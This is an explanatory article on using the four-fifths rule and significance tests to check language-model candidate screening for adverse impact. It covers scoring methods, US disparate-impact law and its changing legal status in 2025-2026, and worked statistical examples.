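# The four-fifths rule as a test for bias in language-model candidate screening and interview scoring

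## How language models screen candidates, and what the four-fifths rule measures

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb in US employment law for spotting hiring procedures that pass one group of applicants much less often than another. An employer divides each group's pass rate by the highest group's pass rate and treats a result below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, which means a substantially lower pass rate for one group, whatever the cause or intent. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 with written tests, diploma requirements and interviews by people in mind. Employers now also score résumés and interviews with large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply.

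Nobody has a good count of how many employers use language models to screen candidates. According to *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report from SHRM, the main US association of personnel managers, 46% of organizations expect to use AI in human resources in 2026. Rework, a business publisher summarizing SHRM data, lists recruiting as the most common of those uses, at 27% of organizations. Both figures cover AI of every kind, including tools that only draft job advertisements, so the share of employers that score candidates with a language model must be lower.

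### Four ways to score a candidate

*When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) divides employers' use of AI into sourcing candidates, collecting and assessing information about them, and supporting the hiring decision. A language model can score candidates in several ways during this process.

The simplest method is to assess one résumé at a time. Software puts the job description, the résumé and an instruction about what to return into a prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) contained a job description and a masked résumé, and the model returned a relevance score. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no, on whether to "advance this candidate to a callback (phone screen)". Commercial products tend to divide the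 assessment into parts. In *AI-Assisted Application Review*, a feature of Ashby's recruiting product, the employer writes criteria for each job and the model checks the applicant against each one. A prototype at the United Nations University's UNU Campus Computing Centre has the model extract the requirements from the job posting before it assesses anyone. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a system for Japanese graduate recruitment, adds a selection of sample résumés to the prompt as reference points.

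A model can also rank candidates, either in pairs or as a batch. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes a trade-off. Scoring candidates one at a time takes little compute, but the scores are poorly calibrated across candidates. Ranking a list comes closer to producing the shortlist a recruiter wants, but the result is sensitive to the order of the list. The effect of order can be large. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), four models compared pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified by design. All four picked the better candidate more often when that résumé came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first.

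An employer with thousands of applicants may not want to pay for a model to process every résumé in full. A cheaper method uses embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes a list for the job description and one for each résumé, measures how closely each résumé's list points in the same direction as the job description's (usually by the cosine of the angle between them), and keeps the nearest résumés. A larger language model may then rank only those. ConFit v3, a research system in Zhao and Wei's review, re-ranks the top 20. Zhao and Wei point out that even a perfect ranking at that point cannot recover a qualified candidate who was excluded earlier.

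To score an interview, a language model receives the transcript and a rubric that lists competencies and describes weak and strong answers. It returns a rating for each competency. In *Beyond the Resumé*, Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) have the model also ask the questions and revise its estimate of the applicant's abilities as the conversation goes on, though they tested the system only on simulated applicants. An AI can also conduct interviews that humans score. In a large field experiment that Zhao and Wei recount, a firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two, and human recruiters evaluated every interview.

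### Where a score becomes a rejection

A score can harm a candidate only when someone acts on it. The employer may set a cut-off, the score at or above which a candidate passes. It may instead advance a fixed number of candidates from the top of a ranking, or cut the list at the median, as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* does to turn scores into passes and failures. With a yes/no prompt, the model's answer is already the decision. A cut-off can also arise without anyone setting it. If a recruiter sorts 400 applications by score, opens the first 60 and fills the job, the other 340 applicants are excluded because of their place in the ranking.

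The choice among these can by itself determine whether a candidate is shortlisted. Roy and colleagues asked each model both for a score out of 100 and for a decision to shortlist or reject, then looked for the cut-off that best reproduced the model's own decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore corresponds to a shortlisting from the first two models and a rejection from the other two. Scores and decisions can also disagree within one model. MiniMax-M3 gave a suitable résumé for a backend software engineer an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 after the experimenters deleted three required qualifications, but when asked for a decision it shortlisted both versions every time. An employer with a cut-off of 65 would have rejected the weaker résumé on its average score, while one that asked for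 a decision would have shortlisted it.

Surveys differ on how often a person reviews an AI recommendation before a candidate is rejected. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported a survey in which 35% of companies using AI reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage of hiring, and another 39% do so only at the early stages. In a 2026 survey of hiring managers, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said that AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. Both results could be true if a person approves most of the rejections in the HR Dive figures, but neither survey measures how carefully that person checks the recommendation. Some employers forbid rejecting candidates on AI's recommendation. The University of Michigan, in its *Resume Screening* guidance, tells staff to treat AI output as advisory and never as the basis for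 eliminating a candidate.

Discrimination law can apply to a score even if the employer calls it advisory. A selection procedure is any measure or method that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, took the position in *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on algorithmic hiring tools, that this includes software that only informs the decision. It added that an employer may be responsible for a tool's effects even if an outside vendor designed it.

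### Prompts, runs and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model assigns token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* its probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

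Suppose a model answering a yes/no prompt about a borderline candidate gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to about 69%, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to about 55%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer is "yes". At a temperature of 1, this candidate would fail four times in ten with the same résumé, prompt and model. A run is one pass of the candidates through the system, and a configuration is a fixed combination of model version, prompt, rubric, sampling settings and candidate order.

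*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* describes its outputs at temperature 0 as deterministic. They are in theory, and often in practice, but rounding differences in the computers that host a model can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and everything after that token may then change. Roy and colleagues, who also worked at temperature 0, called each model 20 times per résumé to allow for variation between calls. One of MiniMax-M3's averages over 20 calls was 81.2, so the 20 whole-number scores behind it were not all the same.

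Older screening procedures usually had a rule that someone could read, such as a test's answer key or a filter that might discard every application without a nursing license. An auditor can read a language model's prompt, but the prompt only states the task. How much a missing skill counts against two extra years of experience depends on billions of unlabeled numerical weights inside the model. Writing the criteria into the prompt does not ensure that the model applies them reliably. When Roy and colleagues had models mark each qualification on a list as present, absent or unclear, the rate at which they caught a deleted requirement ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The reasons a model gives when asked are also generated text, and Roy and colleagues found that they often diverged from the decision.

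Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued its 2023 guidance, makes the same complaint from the applicant's side. She writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. A check on outcomes avoids this difficulty, at least at first, because it requires only a list of who applied and who passed.

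### Disparate impact and the three steps of a claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The most familiar kind is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of one of those characteristics. The Supreme Court recognized another kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965, Black employees at Duke Power's generating station in North Carolina could work only in the lowest-paid department. When the company dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma, passing scores on two general aptitude tests, or both for the better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone, but according to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had got the better jobs without a diploma, before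 the requirements existed, were doing them well. The Court held unanimously that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation," even if the employer did not mean to exclude anyone, unless the employer can show that the practices relate to the job. Courts call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and personnel specialists usually call it adverse impact.

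A disparate-impact claim goes through up to three steps. The applicant must first identify an employment practice and show that it produces a disparity between groups. If the applicant does so, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This requires validation, which is evidence that the procedure measures or predicts job performance. Under the EEOC's guidance, the procedure must evaluate skills as they relate to the particular job, so a general measure of skills is not enough. An employer that meets this requirement can still lose if an alternative would have worked about as well and excluded fewer people from the affected group. Such alternatives are easy to find with software. The EEOC observed that developing an algorithm may produce several comparably effective versions, and that an employer that considered a less discriminatory one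 but did not adopt it may be liable.

### The impact ratio

The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the federal personnel office, OPM, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 called the guidelines unlawful. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is preparing to rescind them.

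A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, a language model scores their résumés, and 50 of the men and 35 of the women reach the cut-off. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. This is below 0.8, so the rule flags the procedure. If 40 women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the rule would not have flagged it.

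A ratio of 0.70 calls for a justification, but it doesn't establish that the employer broke the law, because it doesn't measure whether the score is related to the job. If the job requires a license and a smaller share of the women in this pool hold one, that may fully justify the gap. The EEOC's guidance describes the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for drawing an initial inference and prompting the employer to find out more. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the employer complied with the law either, and courts often prefer a significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

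### Three questions about one pool of candidates

The ratio of 0.70 shows that men and women among those 200 applicants passed at different rates. People who worry about bias in a language model often want to know whether the same candidate would have fared differently under another name. To find out, someone could resubmit the women's 100 résumés with men's names and nothing else changed. If 35 pass again, the names made no difference to the total and the gap came from something else in the résumés, perhaps breaks in employment that the model marks down. If 50 pass, changing the names was enough to close the gap, which points toward disparate treatment.

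The four-fifths rule can also fail to flag a model that penalizes women's names. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of men and women, and 50 of each pass, for a ratio of 1.0, but 60 of the women's résumés would have passed with men's names on them. The women were better qualified on paper, and the penalty on their names canceled that advantage.

A model may also score the same candidate differently on a second run. If the employer resubmitted all 200 original résumés, unaltered, to the same configuration, perhaps 50 men and 35 women would pass again, but ten of the women who passed the first time would fail and ten others would take their places. The impact ratio would be 0.70 in both runs, yet for 20 women the result would depend on which run the employer used. Title VII has no numerical test for this inconsistency, but the inconsistency matters for validation, because a score that changes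 when nothing about the candidate has changed is at best a noisy measure of whether that person can do the job. Consistent scores would not rule out the other two problems, since a model could return the same scores every time and still mark down every résumé with a woman's name on it.

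## The legal status of the four-fifths rule at the end of 2026

The four-fifths rule appears in one paragraph of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted jointly in 1978. The EEOC keeps the Guidelines in the federal regulations as part 1607 of title 29. Congress never enacted the rule, and courts may give the Guidelines weight but don't have to follow them. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that the rule had provided no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Federal agencies are abandoning the Guidelines, but the statute under which rejected applicants sue has not changed.

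### What the Guidelines say

Under section 4(D) of the Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one, with exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. Suppose a model scores 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 50% of the men and 45% of the women pass. The impact ratio is 0.90, but chance alone would almost never produce such a gap between groups this large. An agency could find adverse impact if it also thought that 500 fewer women passing mattered in practice.

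A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.67. But if the ten passes were distributed at random among the 20 applicants, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about two times in three. The same exception applies when the applicant pool is unusual, for example because a special recruiting program brought in candidates who would not normally apply. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at a longer period, or at the results of the same procedure when "used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere."

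The unit of analysis is the job. Section 4(C) covers the total selection process for a job, and under section 15 most employers should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force or of the employer's relevant workforce. This requires records of applicants by sex and by race or ethnic group, though an employer with many applicants may keep them for only a suitable sample. If an employer has no data and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

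The Guidelines do not cover age or disability. Section 2(D) leaves them to other statutes, so a model could reject nearly every applicant over 50 without affecting any ratio calculated under the Guidelines. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims for age in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer can defeat one by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring such claims. Age is nevertheless the basis of the collective claim in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over screening software. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits unjustified criteria that screen out even one person because of a disability, and a comparison of group rates can easily miss such a case.

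A low ratio matters mainly because it triggers a duty to validate. Under section 3(A) of the Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets the conditions of section 6, which covers cases where a formal study is not feasible or not needed. An employer need not validate a procedure that has no adverse impact.

The Guidelines accept three kinds of validity study. For a language model that scores résumés, a criterion-related study would compare the scores with a measure of job performance, such as supervisors' later ratings of the people hired. A content study would show that what the model assesses is representative of important parts of the job, which is easier to show for a graded work sample than for a résumé. A construct study would need to show that the score measures a characteristic, such as verbal reasoning, that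 is important to doing the job well. Section 9 rules out relying on a vendor's reputation or promotional literature in place of evidence of validity. The study should also cover alternatives with less adverse impact, including other ways of using the same procedure.

Some of these standards are hard to apply to language models. Section 5(E) says that employers should administer and score selection procedures under standardized conditions. Recruiters who word their prompts differently are not doing that. Even with a fixed prompt, it is debatable whether a model meets the standard if it can score the same résumé differently on the next run. Section 5(G) says that evidence sufficient to support a pass/fail screen may not be sufficient to support a ranking. Section 5(H) says that cut-offs should normally reflect acceptable proficiency in the workforce. If a recruiter opens the first 60 of 400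 ranked résumés and stops, the cut-off reflects only the recruiter's time. The Guidelines allow a higher cut-off when people below it have little chance of selection, but only if the employer has properly validated the ranking. The employer should still consider the adverse impact.

### Which procedure the ratio describes

All of this assumes that someone can identify the procedure. Suppose two recruiters use the same model to fill openings for the same job, and each writes their own prompt. Each recruiter receives 100 applications from men and 100 from women.

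| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recruiter's prompt | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Second recruiter's prompt | 40 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 96 of 200 | 0.96 |

The four-fifths rule flags both prompts if each counts as a separate procedure, one for its effect on women and the other for its effect on men, but it flags nothing if the procedure is the company's screening tool as a whole.

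The Guidelines' definition of a selection procedure, in section 16(Q), includes single measures and combinations of measures, from written tests to casual interviews and unscored application forms. *Employee Selection Procedures*, a set of questions and answers from OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, uses much the same words. A model's score, a combination of scores from different prompts, and the whole process from application to offer all qualify, so the definition doesn't settle which of them the four-fifths rule should be applied to.

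Other passages favor treating a reworded prompt as a new procedure, at least when the new wording changes who passes. The Guidelines let an agency consider a procedure's results at another employer only if that employer used it in the same manner, and they may require new evidence when an employer turns a pass/fail screen into a ranking. It would be odd to require new evidence for that change but not for a rewritten list of criteria. Section 4(C) supports the opposite reading, because the agencies will usually not examine the components of a selection process if the total process for the job shows no adverse impact. For the two recruiters above, the agencies would compute a ratio of 0.96 and probably not investigate further.

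The Supreme Court has refused to let employers use this "bottom line" as a defense in court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required candidates for permanent promotion to supervisor to pass a written test. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, so the overall result favored Black candidates. The Court held that Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded.

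*Teal* matters a great deal for language models because employers often use them at the first stage. If a model rejects women at a high rate and human interviewers later favor the women who remain, the final hires may be balanced, but the women the model rejected can still challenge that stage. The same applies to an embedding filter that discards résumés before a larger model reads the rest. *Teal* was about stages in sequence, and the two recruiters in the table work side by side, but the reasoning seems to carry over because a woman who failed under the first prompt gains nothing from other women's success under the second.

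In *Watson*, the Supreme Court held that disparate-impact analysis can apply to subjective decisions as well as to tests, because otherwise an employer could escape the law by adding an interview to any test. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on supervisors' opinions. The holding largely rules out the argument that a prompt is exempt because it only writes down recruiters' judgment.

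A later case makes it harder to challenge many recruiters at once. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked at Walmart tried to bring one class action over pay and promotion decisions that the company left to local managers. The Court rejected the class because the women had not shown that the managers used their discretion in a common way. A company whose recruiters write their own prompts could make the same argument. The applicants would have a better answer than the women in *Dukes* did, because all the prompts use the same model. They would still need evidence that the model shifts results in the same direction under most of the prompts, which it does not do in the table.

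Title VII, as amended by the Civil Rights Act of 1991, requires an applicant to show that each particular practice they challenge causes a disparate impact. But if the applicant can show that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis," the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A prompt that asks for a single score based on education, experience and writing quality looks like a good candidate for this exception, since nobody can tell from the score how much each factor contributed. The effect of the cut-off can be separated, because anyone who has the scores can move it and count who would have passed. The effect of choosing one prompt over another can also be separated if the employer kept the résumés and can still run the same version of the model. An employer that saved only the names of the people it hired could make that separation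 impossible, which would let applicants argue for treating the whole process as one practice.

No clear rule determines when a new prompt becomes a new practice. Until courts provide one, an employer that wants to defend itself at any level of analysis needs to record which prompt, model version and cut-off it applied to each candidate.

### Federal agencies withdraw

The EEOC's 2023 guidance on algorithms applied the four-fifths rule to hiring software. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, in the first days of the second Trump administration. The removal did not change the law, because the guidance only explained how the agency read Title VII and the Guidelines, but it left employers without a current EEOC document on how to test an algorithm for adverse impact.

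Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible," according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Executive Order Addresses Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). A president can't repeal a statute by order but can tell agencies which cases to bring, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC dropped the disparate-impact theory as a result. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. In 2026 it adopted a new National Enforcement Plan, which Fisher Phillips' *DOJ Says EEOC Guidance on Unintentional Bias Is Unconstitutional* describes as giving disparate treatment priority over disparate impact.

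Whether the EEOC investigates matters even to an applicant who plans to sue privately. Title VII requires a complaint to the EEOC before a lawsuit, and an investigation can uncover selection rates that a rejected applicant has no other way to see before suing. Without an investigation, the applicant must gather enough evidence alone to start a lawsuit, then ask the court to order the employer to disclose the rest.

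### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the agency has interpreted them. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the provisions are unconstitutional under that interpretation.

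The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion argues that if an employer can be liable for a gap between groups, the safest course is to prevent the gap, and the easiest way to do that is to take race into account. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, then threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would have lost such a suit. The Office argues that a law that pushes employers toward such decisions makes the government responsible for discrimination that it could not practice directly. To avoid striking down the statute, the opinion reads disparate impact as a tool for detecting probable intentional discrimination, and proposes three corrections.

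The first makes the employer's defense much easier. An employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that selection procedures are job-related. Its examples include aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school diplomas. A language model's score isn't among them, but the presumption is broad enough that an employer would surely claim it. Under this reading, a practice could create liability only if it had no plausible connection to the job, so almost any prompt containing the job description would pass.

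Under the second correction, an applicant must show, from the first complaint onward, that the particular practice caused the gap, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. This correction departs least from existing law, because the statute already requires the applicant to identify a practice that causes the impact. It could still be decisive in a case about a language model, because an applicant usually knows only that he or she was rejected, and may not know whether a model scored the application, let alone which prompt it used.

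The third correction is that the applicant must prove that another practice would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the applicant loses. Prompts are easy to write, so an applicant with access to the system could propose dozens of alternatives. Proving that one of them picks employees as well as the employer's prompt is much harder, especially if the employer has never measured how well its own prompt works.

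On validation, the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study, and argues that Title VII requires no such documentation. It also objects to the Guidelines' assurance that employers need not validate a procedure that has no adverse impact. An employer can't know whether a procedure has an adverse impact until it has sorted its applicants by race and sex, and the Office says that nearly every practice affects some group. This is a fair description of how the four-fifths rule works. Whether it is a constitutional defect depends on whether counting outcomes by race amounts to deciding by race, and an employer can count outcomes by race without using race to make its decisions.

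Still, employers who adjust a model after seeing its results risk the problem in *Ricci*. An employer that discards a completed ranking because too few Black candidates passed may be in New Haven's position. Title VII also prohibits adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer can't raise a low ratio by lowering the passing score for one group. *Ricci* does allow employers to consider, before they use a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Comparing several prompts on old applications is therefore safer than rewriting the prompt after real candidates have their results.

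### The reply from former officials

On July 1 the EEO Leaders, a group of former EEOC officials that includes former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. The group argues that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. It points out that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pushes employers into decisions based on race. The former officials call disparate-impact law one of the few legal safeguards that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. They think the opinion would give employers wide latitude to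 use screening tools, including AI, that nobody has validated against the job.

Burrows developed the argument in September, writing that the law prohibits only unjustified impact and protects people of every race and both sexes, so it doesn't force an employer to favor anyone. She also disputes the opinion's use of *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act. That case was about a state that deliberately used race to draw a congressional district, while Title VII's employment provisions are race-neutral. To show what the law can do, she cites a trucking company that paid to settle an EEOC suit in 2021. The company had rejected women as drivers based on a test, without evidence that the test was related to the job, though many of the women had already done such work successfully.

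The former officials have the stronger argument on the statute's text. In 1989 the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* that the applicant must ultimately persuade the court that a practice lacks a business justification. Congress overrode that holding in 1991 and required the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A presumption that practices are job-related gives employers back much of the advantage they had under *Wards Cove*. The third correction has a similar weakness. The opinion cites *Wards Cove* for its demanding test of alternatives, but the 1991 act restores the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided that case.

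The constitutional question is more open. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned that they could raise serious constitutional problems if liability were not limited. *Callais* shows that the present Court is willing to narrow a civil rights statute because of such concerns. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court.

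### The plan to rescind the Guidelines

The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) acted first, issuing an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations, with 60 days for comment. Federal agencies must still use selection procedures that are job-related and based on a sound job analysis. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives the rule's effective date as July 31, 2026, and notes that the rule left in place the EEOC's copy of the Guidelines, which is the one that matters to private employers.

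The EEOC has been rescinding related documents piecemeal. On June 30 it rescinded two documents on voluntary affirmative action, according to Husch Blackwell. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

The agency has split its work on the Guidelines into two parts. The National Law Review reports that the part that interprets the law, including the validation framework, is at the final-rule stage, and that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The record-keeping part is only at the proposed-rule stage, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Law360 reported that by October 20 the rescission had gone to the White House for review. News coverage up to early December shows no final rule, so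 the four-fifths rule appears to remain in the regulations, though it would be removed within a month or two if the agency keeps to its schedule. For a while after that, employers might have to keep records of applicants by race and sex under regulations that no longer include instructions for using them.

Rescission by the EEOC would not remove the Guidelines from all federal regulations. The agency says its action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them, and the Labor Department's version for federal contractors, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the eCFR in June 2026. But that version now governs little, because it rests largely on Executive Order 11246, which required contractors to take affirmative action and which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

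### What an applicant can still use

Private applicants can still sue under Title VII, which still contains the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC. The department's announcement of the opinion was therefore too strong for private lawsuits when it said that businesses can use tests related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII simply because groups get different results. The opinion cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, to argue that an agency's interpretation carries no weight unless it is the best reading of the law. Under the same decision, judges do not have to defer to the Justice Department's interpretation either.

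If the Guidelines are withdrawn, courts could still consider impact ratios and significance tests, because neither calculation depends on the Guidelines. Employers would lose the EEOC's statement that a ratio above 0.8 will generally not count against them. The duty to justify a practice would remain because it comes from the statute, but without the Guidelines' detailed standards for how to do so. Courts have not always required a formal validation study. In *Watson*, four justices said that an employer need not produce one in every case, even for a standardized test.

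State disparate-impact law also remains in force. Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional* lists California, New York and Texas among the states with their own disparate-impact rules, which the Justice Department's opinion does not control. California has gone furthest in applying those rules to software. Its regulations on automated-decision systems, in effect since October 1, 2025, require employers to keep related records for four years and make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. California's employment regulations also adopt the federal Guidelines by reference, citing the 1978 text, so the four-fifths rule could outlast the federal Guidelines there. California's law also covers age and disability, which the Guidelines do not.

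The disparate-impact rules that New Jersey adopted under its Law Against Discrimination in December 2025 cover automated hiring tools. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating in recruitment or hiring, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. It also requires employers to give notice that they use AI. The amendment sets no numerical threshold, so a selection-rate ratio of 0.81, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule, does not by itself show that an employer has complied.

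In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required employers, from February 2026, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature later postponed this to June 30, 2026, and work on a replacement began before that date, so employers there have to check which version applies. New York City requires employers that use certain automated tools to publish impact ratios, under a local law that doesn't depend on the federal Guidelines remaining in force.

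## How the ratio and the significance tests err with any scorer

Even if a scorer always gives the same application the same score, as a written test with an answer key nearly does, an employer can't determine its effect on men and women from one pool of applicants alone. The people who applied are only some of those who might have. Significance tests account for this and the four-fifths rule doesn't, but the tests mislead in other ways, and the two methods often disagree about the same applicants. Statisticians began publishing on these problems about a year after the Guidelines appeared.

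### Testing a gap against chance

Suppose 40 men and 20 women apply for a job, and 20 of the men and 7 of the women pass. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio is 0.70, the same as in the earlier example with 100 men and 100 women. The pooled two-proportion *z*-test compares the gap between the rates with the gaps that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

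*z* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two selection rates, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for all applicants combined, in this case 27 of 60, or 45%. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by 0.136 gives a *z* of 1.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 27% of the time. By convention, a result is significant if that probability is below 5%, which requires a *z* above 1.96. With 100 men and 100 women at the same rates, *z* is 2.1 and the probability is about 3%.

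The *z*-test relies on an approximation that gets worse as the numbers get smaller. Fisher's exact test avoids it by taking the numbers of men, women and passes as given and working out how often each possible split would occur if someone dealt out the passes at random. With *m* passes in all, the probability that exactly *k* of them go to women is

C(*n*<sub>2</sub>, *k*) × C(*n*<sub>1</sub>, *m* − *k*) / C(*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>, *m*)

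where *n*<sub>2</sub> is the number of women and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The splits at least as unlikely as the observed one are those in which 7 or fewer women pass, or 11 or more. Their probabilities add up to 41%. The *z*-test's figure was 27% because it approximates a count of whole people with a smooth curve.

Neither figure is near 5%, so the choice of test makes no difference for these 60 applicants, but it can when the figures are closer to that threshold. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, note that Fisher's test and the chi-squared test (which for two groups is equivalent to the *z*-test) are both considered reliable but occasionally disagree, and that a court must then choose between them based on the facts of the case. Fisher's test suits an employer that always advances the top 60 candidates,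 because the total number of passes is fixed in advance.

A confidence interval for the ratio is often more useful than either test, since it gives a range of true ratios that are compatible with the data. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers who pass, the usual 95% interval is, on a logarithmic scale,

ln(*p*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>) ± 1.96 × √(1/*x*<sub>2</sub> − 1/*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1/*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*n*<sub>1</sub>)

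and undoing the logarithm gives the two ends. The table applies it to three pools, the last of which is the pool of 20,000 from the discussion of section 4(D).

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | *z* | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.1 | 0.36 to 1.37 |
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

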